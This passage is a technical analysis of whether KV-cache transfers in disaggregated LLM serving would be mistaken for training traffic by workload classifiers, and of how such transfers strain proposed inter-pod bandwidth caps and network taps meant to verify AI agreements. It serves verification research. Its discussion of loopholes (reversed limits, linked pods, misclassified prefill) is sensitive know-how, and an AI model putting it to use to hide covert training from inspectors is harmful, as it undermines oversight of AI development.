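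A checkpoint often would not pass through that card. In the cluster Wu and colleagues describe, checkpoints go through the storage card. Yao and He write a 923-gigabyte checkpoint every 15 steps to a disk inside the training server. This is faster than writing to shared storage, but they lose the checkpoint if the server has to be replaced.

Model loading goes the other way. Before a server can answer requests, it needs the model's weights. For Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format, these take up 810 gigabytes, as much as the caches of about 16 prompts of 100,000 tokens each. A new decode server would have an index near −1 before its first request arrived. Servers load weights when they start or change models, so these transfers are rare compared with cache transfers. According to Zhang, the Mooncake transfer engine can carry both weights and caches.

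### New weights in reinforcement learning

The one-way transfers that most resemble serving traffic come from reinforcement learning. Many systems generate the model's attempts at a task, called rollouts, on one group of machines and train the model on a second group. After each training step, the training machines send the new weights to the generation machines.

Yao and He trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion weights plus a large fixed lookup table, on software-engineering tasks. They used one eight-GPU server for training and three for generation. After every step, the training server sent about 260 gigabytes of weights to six inference engines, in pieces of at most one gibibyte. This took 18.6 seconds on average, most of it spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. The network transfer alone would take about 0.7 seconds per receiving server.

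In this setup, the training server mostly sends data, like a prefill server. Its eight GPUs exchange gradients over links inside the server, so no gradients cross the network between servers. It receives the training batch, which includes about 37 gigabytes of data on which experts the model used for each token. Its index is +0.75 if it sends the weights once and the generation servers pass them on, and +0.91 if it sends a separate copy to each of the three generation servers. These values count all the server's network cards together. The batch may well arrive through an ordinary network card, in which case the index for the RDMA cards alone would be even closer to +1.

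A larger trainer has a different traffic pattern, because its gradient exchange also crosses the network. In *OrchestrRL* (2026), Tan, Feng and colleagues recorded the traffic matrix of a reinforcement learning job on 72 H800 GPUs, 32 for training and 40 for generation. The training GPUs ran collectives within fixed sets and exchanged data between neighboring pipeline stages. The generation GPUs communicated almost only within small separate groups. Traffic between the training and generation GPUs was rare and came in bursts. The training GPUs sent weights, and the generation GPUs returned finished samples in small messages. *AuroraRL* (2026) also describes the returned samples as very small.

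Each GPU can send a similar number of bytes when transferring new weights as when transferring caches. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) used *fabric-lib* to move the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. At one byte per weight, and assuming the inference GPUs hold four copies of the model, each training GPU sends about 16 gigabytes and each inference GPU receives about 31. For a 100,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, each of eight prefill GPUs sends 6.5 gigabytes of cache. Perplexity, which developed the library, also uses it for its cache transfers and expert traffic.

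| One-way transfer | Size | When it happens | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache, Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 tokens | 52 GB, varies with the prompt | For each request | One decode instance |
| Loading Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | When a server starts or changes models | Each server or group that will hold a copy |
| New weights, Yao and He | 260 GB every time | After each step, about every 22 minutes | All six inference engines |
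| New weights, Licker and colleagues | About 1 TB per copy | After each step | All 128 inference GPUs |
| Checkpoint, Yao and He | 923 GB | Every 15 steps, or about 5.6 hours | A disk in the same server |

KV-cache traffic differs most clearly from training traffic in who receives it. A router directs each cache to one decode instance, while new weights go to all the generation machines, in the same amount each time. The senders and receivers of weights can also be fixed. Licker and colleagues work out at the start which training GPU will send which weights to which inference GPU, and reuse that plan after every step.

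Weight updates are also fairly regular. In the 11 iterations that Yao and He report, each took between 19 and 28 minutes. The periodicity is 0.14, which is much closer to even spacing than to random arrivals.

Two techniques make weight updates harder to recognize. Some systems relay the weights, so a receiver also becomes a sender. In the job Tan and colleagues recorded, one group of generation GPUs received the weights and broadcast them to its peers. *Laminar* (2025) also uses relays. If a relaying group sends a separate copy to each of four others, its index during the update is +0.6. Other systems send less data. AuroraRL cut the data sent per step by a factor of 79 for Qwen3-8B. With two bytes per weight, that would shrink the update from about 16 gigabytes to about 0.2, less than the cache of a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

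### When training contains real cache transfers

Reinforcement learning can also use prefill–decode disaggregation to generate its rollouts. Lou and colleagues name three production systems that do this: RollArt and the systems behind the GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2 models. The traces in DualPath likewise come from DeepSeek's production training of agents. Cache transfers in such a system use the same software and have the same sizes and direction as those in a public service.

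How common disaggregated rollouts become will depend on the task. Tan and colleagues studied math problems, where a short prompt leads to a long answer, and saw less need to separate prefill from decode. Agents have more to gain because every tool result adds text that needs prefill. Lou and colleagues compared disaggregated and mixed rollouts with three models on up to 128 GPUs. Their system was 1.11 to 4.05 times as fast as the mixed setup on agent tasks, but slower in most settings on math. The system forecasts demand over the next ten seconds and switches machines between prefill and decode to match, so the direction of a machine's traffic can change within minutes. *PEARL* (2026) found smaller differences on software-engineering tasks with 16 GPUs. Disaggregation was 9.7% faster with batches of 32 but 6.1% slower with batches of 96.

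Observing a genuine cache transfer therefore does not rule out training. Most of the servers can even be running inference, as three of the four did in Yao and He's system. An inspector would have to look for weight updates sent from a trainer to the inference servers. An ordinary service receives new weights only when the operator deploys a new model or adds a server, not every 20 minutes.

Keys and values computed with old weights do not match the new weights, so the system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears its caches at every weight update. Lou and colleagues note that unfinished rollouts then need a new prefill of their whole context. If generation is disaggregated, many prefill machines should therefore send full-size caches at once after each weight update. This follows from how the systems work, but no published measurement confirms it.

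Whether an inspector needs to find such training depends on the agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on ruling out large pre-training runs, the initial training on huge amounts of text. They say that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Under a limit on pre-training alone, the main task is to detect large gradient exchanges, which remain balanced in both directions. If the limit also covered reinforcement learning, a pool of machines with normal serving traffic could be part of a violation.

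## Would a workload classifier confuse them?

A workload classifier infers what accelerators are doing from measurements such as power or traffic, without reading the data they process. No published study appears to have tested one on cache transfers. Existing studies measured single GPUs or single servers, simulated the power draw of a whole data center, or used network records from training only. Their results still give some indication of where a classifier would go wrong.

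### What researchers have tested

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the broadest test, covering 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Once a second, they read nine counters on each GPU, which measure how busy the GPU and its memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on 30-second windows from runs that were not used to train it. It labeled 1.1% of training windows as other work and 3.06% of the other windows as training.

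None of the nine counters reads the network card or NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of their success on multi-GPU training to NVLink patterns, but their classifier could have detected these only indirectly, for example through power draw. Every run stayed within one server of at most eight GPUs, so no cache crossed a network. They also say they did not cover serving many users at once.

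The PCIe counters would probably register a cache transfer, because the data leaves the GPU over PCIe in both of the routes to the network card that Ding and colleagues describe. In the newer route, the card reads the GPU's memory directly. In the older one, the server's processor first has the cache copied into ordinary memory. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, which documents a closely related set of metrics, defines them as PCIe traffic from and to the GPU, with no exception for network cards. A transfer over NVLink would not appear in these counters. No published readings confirm any of this. A once-a-second reading would also capture a 0.13-second burst in full only if the counter averaged over the whole second.

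Gradients exchanged between servers would raise the same PCIe counters. The classifier was trained on neither kind of traffic, so its label for a GPU that suddenly sends 6.5 gigabytes is hard to predict.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a measurement that the operator's software cannot falsify. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work cover 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

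This study's inference recordings consist entirely of forward passes over whole prompts, as in prefill, at the same batch sizes as the training recordings. They are therefore the best evidence that the computation on a prefill GPU differs measurably from training, although the study includes no network measurements or disaggregated serving. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, a step absent from prefill in which the GPU changes the weights. The current dips briefly during this step, probably because memory bandwidth limits the work.

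Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) looked for the rhythm of training steps in a building's total power draw. Their program splits a five-minute recording into 16-second frames and searches for a cycle that stands out in each frame and drifts only slowly between frames. In simulation it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

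The simulated inference, however, was ordinary mixed serving, in which prefill appears as a 0.1-second pulse at random times, about every 12 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a pool of servers dedicated to prefill may have a cycle like that of training. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, at the speed assumed earlier, eight GPUs that prefill 8,192-token prompts one after another take about 2.1 seconds per prompt. That is 0.48 cycles per second, within the program's search range of 0.3 to 1.7. In a large pool, the cycles of independent servers would partly cancel out, so the risk of confusion is greatest for a small pool or one whose scheduler starts all the servers together.

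*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the only study with real network traffic. It describes a tool for finding slow training jobs on a cloud platform. The platform's switches record the sender, receiver, size, start time and duration of each flow of data. From one minute of these records, the tool identified 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it also correctly labeled every communicating pair as exchanging either gradients or pipeline activations.

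The tool uses pauses in the traffic between a pair of GPUs to divide it into training steps, then counts the different flow sizes in each step. If the steps usually have only one size, it labels the pair as pipeline. Otherwise, it labels the pair as data-parallel. It then extends the data-parallel label to any pair whose GPUs are already linked through other data-parallel pairs.

These rules have no category for traffic that isn't training. In a disaggregated service, prompts differ in length, so a busy pair of prefill and decode GPUs would show transfers of several sizes between pauses, and the tool would label their traffic as gradients. A quiet pair might send one cache at a time and look like a pipeline at first, but each prefill GPU sends to many decode GPUs, so the last rule would probably relabel that pair as data-parallel too. The rules also ignore which side sent the data, which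 is the best clue to the mistake. None of this matters for the tool's purpose, since its developers knew that the platform ran training, but it would matter to an inspector who used the same rules on unknown machines.

### When a detector has never seen prefill

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to build a detector. In the default approach, the inspector records examples of training and other work, then fits a classifier to tell them apart. In a signature check, the inspector records the operator's permitted work on the operator's own machines, and later flags any work that doesn't match those recordings.

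*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check on 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200. The detector learned from examples of decode, prefill and idle time, and gave high scores to five-second windows that were easy to separate from those examples. It flagged 1 of 170 prefill windows as undeclared work when the examples included prefill, and all of them when they didn't.

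Kimpson also ran other detectors on the same prefill recording. Two of them are forests fitted to the data that Gargiulo and Kulp published.

| Detector | Prefill windows flagged | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check with decode, prefill and idle | 1 of 170 | Undeclared work |
| Signature check without prefill | 100% | Undeclared work |
| Signature check with decode only, alarm threshold set on decode and idle | 0% | Undeclared work |
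| Classifier fitted on the same GPU, with prefill among its examples | 4% | Training |
| Forest fitted to undisguised work | 2.4% | Training |
| Forest fitted to undisguised work and disguised training | 100% | Training |

The last two rows use the same method and differ only in whether the examples included disguised training. A plausible reason for the jump is that disguised training looks more like inference, so a detector that learns to catch it moves its boundary toward inference and misclassifies prefill as training.

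The detector that flagged no prefill also missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, because its alarm threshold was too high. Its examples did not include idle time, so idle time scored as very unusual and pushed the threshold up. An inspector who saw only that the detector flagged nothing during permitted work would have had no reason to doubt it.

The missing class would be larger in a disaggregated service than in this experiment. Recordings of conventional serving contain GPUs that alternate between prefill and decode, but none that does only one, and they contain no cache transfers. Kimpson's results suggest that a classifier can get every example of such a class wrong, and that overall accuracy is a poor guide to this error. Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised workload at a time and still averaged 97.6% on the missing one. But with about 90 such workloads, one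 that was always misclassified would lower an average over workloads by only about one percentage point.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about network traffic. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and measured electric current but not communication between chips. All the prefill came from a single run of about 14 minutes. The 1 in 170 and 4% figures come from windows the detectors were trained on, so they may be too favorable. The two forests are also imperfect copies of the published detector. The one for undisguised work, refitted at a lower sampling rate, reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%. The experiment shows that leaving out prefill can cause complete failure, but not how often a network classifier would fail.

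### Feature by feature

A network traffic classifier would rely on some or all of the six features in this table. Each cell shows whether an inspector using only that row's feature would confuse cache transfers with the kind of training traffic at the top of the column.

| Feature | Gradients | Pipeline activations | Weight distribution | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a single transfer | Some weight updates measured, the rest inferred from model dimensions and prefill speeds |
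| Five-minute average | Yes for a large pool, less so for one server, whose average varies more | Yes | Sometimes, but updates 20 minutes apart leave most readings near zero | Inferred |
| Millisecond trace | Rarely, unless prompts are equal and servers start together | Yes over a few seconds, if the cache goes out layer by layer | Yes for one burst, rarely over several updates | Rhythm of training measured, cache pattern inferred |
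| Direction index | No, unless expert traffic or stored prefixes bring it near 0 | No, with the same exceptions | Yes, both go one way | Inferred |
| Traffic matrix | No in most services | No in most services, because activations bring gradients back | Only in small deployments | Training partners measured, cache partners inferred |
| Message sizes | Yes within one step, rarely over many | Yes for a long prompt sent layer by layer | Rarely over several updates, because their size repeats | Training sizes measured, cache sizes inferred |

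*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* describes gradient messages as large flows of equal size, while Jiang and colleagues find that gradients between one communicating pair usually travel in flows of several sizes. Both can be true if the sizes differ within a step and repeat in the next. The repetition matters to an inspector because KV-cache transfers for prompts of different lengths would not produce it.

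No published measurement supports the cells on the direction of cache transfers, although the physical reasoning is simple. The volume cells are less certain because volume depends on the model, the batch size and the router.

The traffic matrix is the most useful of the six because it shows the direction and receiver of each transfer. To fill it in, an inspector would need flow records like those Jiang and colleagues collected from switches.

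Scher and Thiergart list several differences between training and inference that an inspector might use, and call them speculative. One is that inference needs to send only tokens between pods, which is false when prefill and decode are in different pods, because the cache must also be sent. Another is that data in inference can flow in one direction only. Cache transfers fit this description, except in systems such as DualPath.

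### The argument for confusion

1. *A classifier learns from examples, and the published ones had no examples of disaggregated serving.* This is true of every study described above.
2. *A prefill machine resembles a training machine.* Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 inference setups and found that 101 performed a similar number of operations per byte of memory traffic to training. Some were prefill of small language models. The computation is therefore similar by that measure. The claim that the network traffic is similar rests on calculated volumes.
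3. *A classifier will label unfamiliar work as training if training is the closest thing it knows.* The forest that had seen disguised training did this with every prefill window, but the forest that had not did so with only 2.4%.

If all three premises hold, some classifiers will mistake prefill machines for training machines. The third premise is the weakest, because whether a classifier makes this mistake depends on details that an inspector cannot infer from its overall accuracy.

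*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning with disaggregated rollouts is already one example, because a classifier could recognize every cache transfer correctly and still not determine whether the machines were part of a training run.

### The argument against confusion

1. *Training leaves signs that serving lacks.* These are the backward pass, the optimizer update and gradient synchronization.
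2. *A classifier can detect these signs.* Gargiulo and Kulp did so in the current of one GPU, and Jiang and colleagues in the network flows of a thousand. Neither had cache transfers in the background.
3. *Cache transfers do not imitate the signs.* Their sizes and timing normally follow users' requests. The random arrivals that Liu and colleagues assume are a fair approximation when many prefill instances work independently. Synchronized offline work is the exception.
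4. *The inspector's measurements are detailed enough.* With flow records or one-second readings in both directions, they probably are. With five-minute totals of bytes sent, they are not.

A classifier probably would not confuse KV-cache transfer with training traffic if it was trained on examples from disaggregated services and can use the traffic's direction and receivers. Reinforcement learning would then be the main difficulty. But there is no good reason to trust its classification of a prefill machine if it was trained only on conventional serving or has only coarse averages to work from.

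Both arguments assume an honest operator, and several of the studies found that detection becomes less reliable when an operator deliberately disguises training.

### False alarms among 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a company uses 10,000 GPUs for serving and none for training. If an inspector ran a classifier with a 3.06% false-positive rate on each GPU, it would raise about 306 false alarms in every 30-second window, or about 881,000 over the 2,880 windows in a day.

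Suppose instead that 100 more GPUs were secretly training. The classifier would flag about 99 of them in each window, but even with 98% accuracy, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct, because violations are rare.

An inspector could look for groups of flagged GPUs instead of acting on each alarm, because a large training run uses many GPUs at once. In a training job on 1,024 GPUs, the classifier would flag about 1,013, compared with about 31 in a serving group of the same size. The inspector could also wait for repeated flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it flags at least three of five consecutive windows. If errors were independent, applying that rule to the 10,000 GPUs would reduce the 306 false alarms to about 3.

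Kimpson and colleagues extend this by combining evidence over a whole day. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day. Their combined test raised only 3 in 2,000 simulated days. They caution that the test assumes independent errors, and that errors in a real facility may be correlated.

A missing class would produce correlated errors. Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 GPUs only do prefill, as in the SGLang test, and the classifier always misclassifies them. The table compares this case with random errors.

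| Errors | GPUs flagged in one window | GPUs flagged in at least 3 of 5 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 3.06% of all GPUs | 306 | About 3 |
| Every prefill GPU, and 3.06% of the rest | About 2,730 | About 2,500 |

Waiting removes random errors but not systematic ones. Looking for groups of flagged GPUs makes the systematic errors worse, because 2,500 GPUs flagged together look like a large training run.

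Rahman and Tajdari measured the 3.06% rate on a mixture of language models, image models, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs, so it is also not an estimate for a serving fleet. The rate for disaggregated serving could be far lower or close to 100%.

### A test that would settle the question

The test needs a dataset in which the same instruments record training and disaggregated serving on the same kind of cluster. At a minimum, they should record:

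- bytes sent and received by each network card, at intervals of a few milliseconds, which researchers can later average to one second and five minutes;
- the sender, receiver, size and start time of each flow;
- PCIe traffic and power for each GPU, so that the results are comparable with the earlier studies.

The training recordings should include pre-training with several batch sizes and reinforcement learning with and without disaggregated rollouts. The serving recordings should include mixed and disaggregated services, with chat users, coding agents and offline batches. They should also vary the features that change the traffic most, such as the attention design, where prefixes are stored, whether the cache is sent layer by layer, and the ratio of prefill to decode machines. The recordings should span more than one day. In an exploratory check by Kimpson, a signature recorded in a few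 minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same decode work on other days.

Labeling the data would be fairly easy. Lin and colleagues note that the destination, size and start time of a cache transfer are fixed as soon as prefill finishes the cache, so the serving software can log each transfer, just as training software can log its steps. The platform that Jiang and colleagues studied already collects flow records for thousands of GPUs. A platform that also hosts disaggregated serving could add the missing class without new hardware.

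Researchers could then run two tests. To measure how much harm the missing class does, they would fit a classifier only to training and conventional serving traffic, then apply it to disaggregated serving. To measure whether more data solves the problem, they would also fit it to most of the disaggregated services and test it on entire held-out deployments, each with its own model, serving software and cluster. Holding out only some runs or windows of each service would make the test too easy, because the classifier would already have been fitted to other data from the same service.

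The results of both tests should include false alarms for prefill and decode machines separately, and the share of training the classifier detects at the same alarm threshold. Without that share, a classifier that never raised an alarm would look perfect. Repeating the tests with one feature removed at a time would show whether direction and receivers matter as much as expected.

If prefill machines caused no more false alarms than conventional serving in the first test, there would be little reason to worry about confusion. If they caused many in the first test but few in the second, recording disaggregated services before using the classifier would fix the problem. If they caused many in both, the features themselves would be inadequate.

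The number of deployments tested limits how certain the answer can be. Thousands of windows from one service are not independent evidence, because the classifier may get all of them right or all of them wrong. If it misclassified none of 20 held-out deployments, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that it would misclassify fewer than about 14% of similar ones.

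## What cache transfers mean for bandwidth limits and traffic recording

A bandwidth cap would spare an inspector the work of classifying workloads. Instead of inferring what a pod is doing, the inspector limits how much data it can exchange with other pods, so that training a large model across many pods becomes too slow to be worthwhile. The argument runs as follows:

1. A large training run needs more accelerators than one pod holds, and its pods must constantly exchange gradients or activations.
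2. A pod that serves a model exchanges only prompts and answers with the outside, and these are small.
3. A cap set between those two amounts therefore slows training severely and leaves serving alone.

Scher and Thiergart compared training and serving traffic for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 GPUs. They estimated that each pod would send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second in training but receive only 85 kilobytes of tokens per second when serving, about 1.5 million times less. They divided the training figure by 10,000 to allow for training methods that communicate less, then by another 100 to slow even those methods a hundredfold. This gave a cap of 1 megabit per second in each direction.

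Their calculation leaves out cache transfers, so the second step of the argument fails if prefill and decode are in different pods.

### An experiment on two servers

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a simple version of the mechanism. Their cluster had two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each server reported byte counts every 15 seconds, which they averaged over five minutes.

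Training Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model across two servers generated an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic on the link between them. When Llama 2 70B answered text prompts, the link carried about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation produced the most traffic of the serving tests, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second. Once the model had loaded, all the serving tests stayed below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, but a training run held to that speed would not finish in a reasonable time.

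The experiment supports the argument only for a service that fits on one server. According to the method description, the text test ran on a single server, although one graph's caption describes it as distributed. The measured rate of 10 kilobytes per second also suggests a single server. One token's activations in Llama 2 70B take about 16 kilobytes, so a model split between the servers could have processed less than one token per second at that rate.

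Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they did not use or account for "inference optimizations like KV caching". Their text test ran on vLLM, which always keeps a KV cache while it generates an answer, so they presumably mean reusing caches between requests or sending them between machines. They also call for a search for production workloads that break their assumption about serving, and disaggregated serving across pods is one such workload.

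### The estimate recomputed for a prefill pod

The same report estimates the traffic of a full-size service running DeepSeek-R1 on a node of 72 GPUs. Assuming 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token, the node would send 1.44 megabytes per second. For training the same model, the report assumes that a node sends and receives 1.34 terabytes of gradients about every ten seconds, or 134 gigabytes per second each way. Training would send about 93,000 times as much as serving.

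Suppose instead that the 72 GPUs only do prefill and that decode runs in another pod. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers and stores its cache in the compressed format that Ma and colleagues describe for DeepSeek-V3.2, with 576 numbers per token and layer. At two bytes per number:

cache bytes per token = 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272

Each token then sends about 35,000 times the two bytes in the original estimate. For the speed of prefill, Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, quotes an average that DeepSeek published, about 73,700 input tokens per second for each eight-GPU server. Nine such servers have 72 GPUs:

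cache traffic = 9 × 73,700 × 70,272 ≈ 46.6 gigabytes per second

This is 373 Gbit/s, which reduces the gap between the training estimate and serving from a factor of 93,000 to about three. DeepSeek's average includes tokens whose cache already existed, so a service that sends only new cache would send less. Even if nine-tenths of the tokens came from the prefix cache and their data did not cross the boundary, the pod would still send 4.7 gigabytes per second.

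Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, this pod could send the cache for only 14 tokens per second. The cache for a prompt of 8,590 tokens, the average in Kimi's traffic, would take ten minutes to reach the decode pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alert for more than 2 gigabytes sent in an hour. A single prompt of 28,500 tokens would trigger it.

They suggest that inspectors could allow infrequent bursts for model loading, which also exceeds the limit. That would not work for cache transfers, because they happen at every request.

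### Lucid Computing's more generous cap

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping a 72-GPU pod's traffic at 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. The pod is an NVIDIA rack large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights. A device at the pod's edge enforces the cap, and a router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods cannot contact each other directly.

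The company has not yet built the design or tested it against attacks. Anthropic's Claude generated the appendix of calculations. The appendix's main formula reproduces its headline results, but the formula's assumptions need independent review.

The cap is based on an estimate of the traffic from the busiest legitimate service. A pod could prefill at most 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 megabytes per second of text, or 5 to 6 megabytes per second with formatting and encryption. Prompts full of images could raise this to 60 megabytes per second. The cap allows 125 megabytes per second, about twice that. Here too, the estimate includes prompts and answers but not caches.

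A prefill-only pod would far exceed the cap. At the speeds measured in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, nine busy eight-GPU instances would need 7.4 Gbit/s for MiMo-V2-Flash with 1K-token prompts and 539 Gbit/s for MiniMax-M2.5 with 32K-token prompts. These benchmarks used H200 GPUs, and the newer chips in the proposed rack would produce cache faster. The 60-second average helps only with isolated transfers, since it allows 7.5 gigabytes per minute, enough for the cache of one DeepSeek-R1 prompt of about 107,000 tokens.

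### Why the pod boundary matters

These figures apply only if the cache leaves the pod. In Lucid Computing's design, one rack can run both phases, and according to the appendix, pods need no traffic between them beyond requests and responses. The cache can move over the links inside the rack, where the cap does not apply. Disaggregated serving is therefore compatible with the design if operators put the machines for both phases in the same pod.

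Whether they can do so depends partly on memory. Prefill and decode instances each need their own copy of the weights. At one byte per weight, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 take 1.3 terabytes, a small part of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory. But two copies of the 6-trillion-weight model take 12 terabytes, leaving only 1.5 terabytes for caches. The operator would have to keep many caches in the rack's slower CPU memory or go back to running both phases on the same GPUs.

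Pod size also matters. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek used 4 servers for each prefill unit and 18 for each decode unit, or 176 GPUs for one of each. That is more than fits in a 72-GPU rack or Scher and Thiergart's 128-GPU pod. A 256-GPU pod would be large enough, but larger pods also permit larger training runs that the cap doesn't limit because their traffic stays inside the pod. Cankaya notes that Google's pods can exceed 9,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model without any traffic between pods.

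Random routing also adds computation for coding agents. The next call in a session usually reaches a pod that does not have the session's cache and cannot fetch it from another pod, so the whole context has to be processed again. In the TraceLab trace, this would mean processing about 24 times as many input tokens as the services did. Lucid Computing allows for the resent text when it sets the cap, but says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

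Fetching the cache under the cap would be slower than recomputing it anyway. For a call with 119,000 tokens of history, DeepSeek-R1's cache would take 67 seconds to arrive at 1 Gbit/s. At the assumed 450,000 tokens per second, the pod could recompute it in about a quarter of a second, ignoring the extra attention work.

### Ways to make room for cache transfers

Keeping prefill and decode in one pod leaves the cap intact, but it limits the operator's choice of hardware. *Prefill-as-a-Service* models a service with a separate prefill cluster of faster GPUs and finds that it gets about 15% more throughput than a uniform cluster of equal cost. Giving up that arrangement would therefore reduce an operator's throughput by about 13%. A small pod is also harder to balance, because in a rack with nine eight-GPU instances, moving one instance from prefill to decode shifts a ninth of the capacity.

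Raising the cap weakens its effect on training in direct proportion. The appendix by Lucid Computing considers an operator who secretly trains a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times the size that the pods can serve. The training state would fill the memory of at least 16 pods, so the operator would have to split the model into a pipeline across them:

slowdown ≥ *r* × 2 × (*S* − 1) × *b* ÷ (*f* × cap)

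Here *r* is the 12,000 tokens per second that one pod could process in unrestricted training, *S* is the number of pipeline stages, 16, and *b* is the size of one token's activations, 32 kilobytes. The factor of 2 accounts for the gradients sent back. *f* is the share of pods that hold the stage a message is meant for, which is 1/16. The router picks pods at random, so only one attempt in 16 succeeds. With a cap of 125 megabytes per second, training takes about 1,500 times as long. If the operator can compress the activations fourfold, that falls to about 370 times, roughly the company's lower bound of 350.

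Cache transfers between pods would require changing the router as well as the cap, because a prefill pod has to reach a particular decode pod. If pods can choose their partners, *f* rises to 1. The appendix then estimates a slowdown of 90 to 220 times without compression and as low as 25 times with it. The table shows those figures divided by the cap that each service would need.

| Traffic that must fit under the cap | Cap per 72 GPUs, Gbit/s | Slowdown of covert training |
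|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, random routing | 1 | At least 350 times |
| Prompts and answers, chosen partners | 1 | 25 to 220 times |
| Caches of MiMo-V2-Flash, 1K-token prompts | 7.4 | 3 to 30 times |
| Caches in Moonshot AI's case study, scaled up from 32 GPUs | 29 | At most 8 times |
| Caches of DeepSeek-R1 at the published rate | 373 | None |
| Caches of MiniMax-M2.5, 32K-token prompts | 539 | None |

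On most uncertain points, the appendix uses assumptions that favor the cheater, so real slowdowns would probably be larger. Even so, a cap high enough for cache transfers from DeepSeek-R1 or MiniMax-M2.5 would no longer serve most of its purpose. A moderate increase would help only services whose models have small caches.

Setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing data would loosen the restriction less than allowing high bandwidth in both directions. Scher and Thiergart suggest basing each limit on a pod's claimed use, though they consider only text. For cache transfers, a prefill pod would get a high outgoing limit and a low incoming one, and a decode pod the reverse. Gradient synchronization requires each pod to send and receive similar amounts of data, so the lower limit would slow every pod that took part. In a training pipeline, activations could pass quickly from a prefill pod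 to a decode pod, but the gradients could not return at the same speed.

No one appears to have tested this arrangement. Scher and Thiergart expect that their similar idea, a one-way pipeline, would need custom network equipment, and they say it is unclear how well it would resist cheating.

Separate caps also rule out some useful designs, such as DualPath, vLLM's mode for long conversations and shared pools of old prefixes. A pod that switched between prefill and decode would need its limits reversed, and each reversal would let it send data it had collected while it could only receive. One reversal a day would hardly help a training run, since even low-communication methods synchronize every few hundred steps, which at the Llama run's pace means about once an hour or more often. But the scheduler that Lou and colleagues built can reassign machines within minutes, and reversals that frequent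 would create a loophole for training.

The operator could instead declare which prefill pods feed which decode pods, and give only those links high capacity. All other traffic would stay under the cap. But if data could flow at full speed both ways, the linked pods would in effect form one larger pod. Linking three 72-GPU pods, one for prefill and two for decode, would give a covert training run 216 GPUs. The linked groups would therefore have to stay small and separate, so the router could not send a cache to whichever decode machine is free.

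Adding a limit on return traffic would make declared links much safer. The limit could not be zero with vLLM's default connector, because the decode side has to request the blocks and confirm their arrival.

For a service that fits in one rack, keeping both phases together is the best of these options. Small declared groups with one-way limits make more sense for services that need different chips for each phase. Their high-capacity links would still need monitoring, because a low limit on return traffic does not reveal what the operator sends the other way.

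### Recording what crosses the network

Cankaya describes a passive network tap, which copies traffic by diverting a small part of the light in a fiber with an optical splitter, without delaying the data. A simple processor timestamps the copy and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, or enough information to reproduce it, and must present it to a secure checking facility when the inspector challenges a hash.

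Only some taps would register cache transfers. The costs in this table are Cankaya's estimates for hardware alone, as a share of the data center's cost. They exclude the cost of the physical security needed to stop an operator from routing traffic around the taps.

| Location of the tap | Cache traffic it would register | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data center | Caches sent to or from another site | Under 0.01% |
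| Storage network | Old caches read from or written to storage | 0.3 to 0.75% |
| Optical links between pods | Transfers from one pod to another | About 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a pod | Transfers between servers in the pod | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | None with passive optical taps | No estimate |

Bandwidth caps and network taps therefore work best with opposite layouts. Putting both phases in one rack keeps cache transfers under the cap, but if the rack is wired with copper, optical taps can't record them. Tapping copper would require help from the makers of the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

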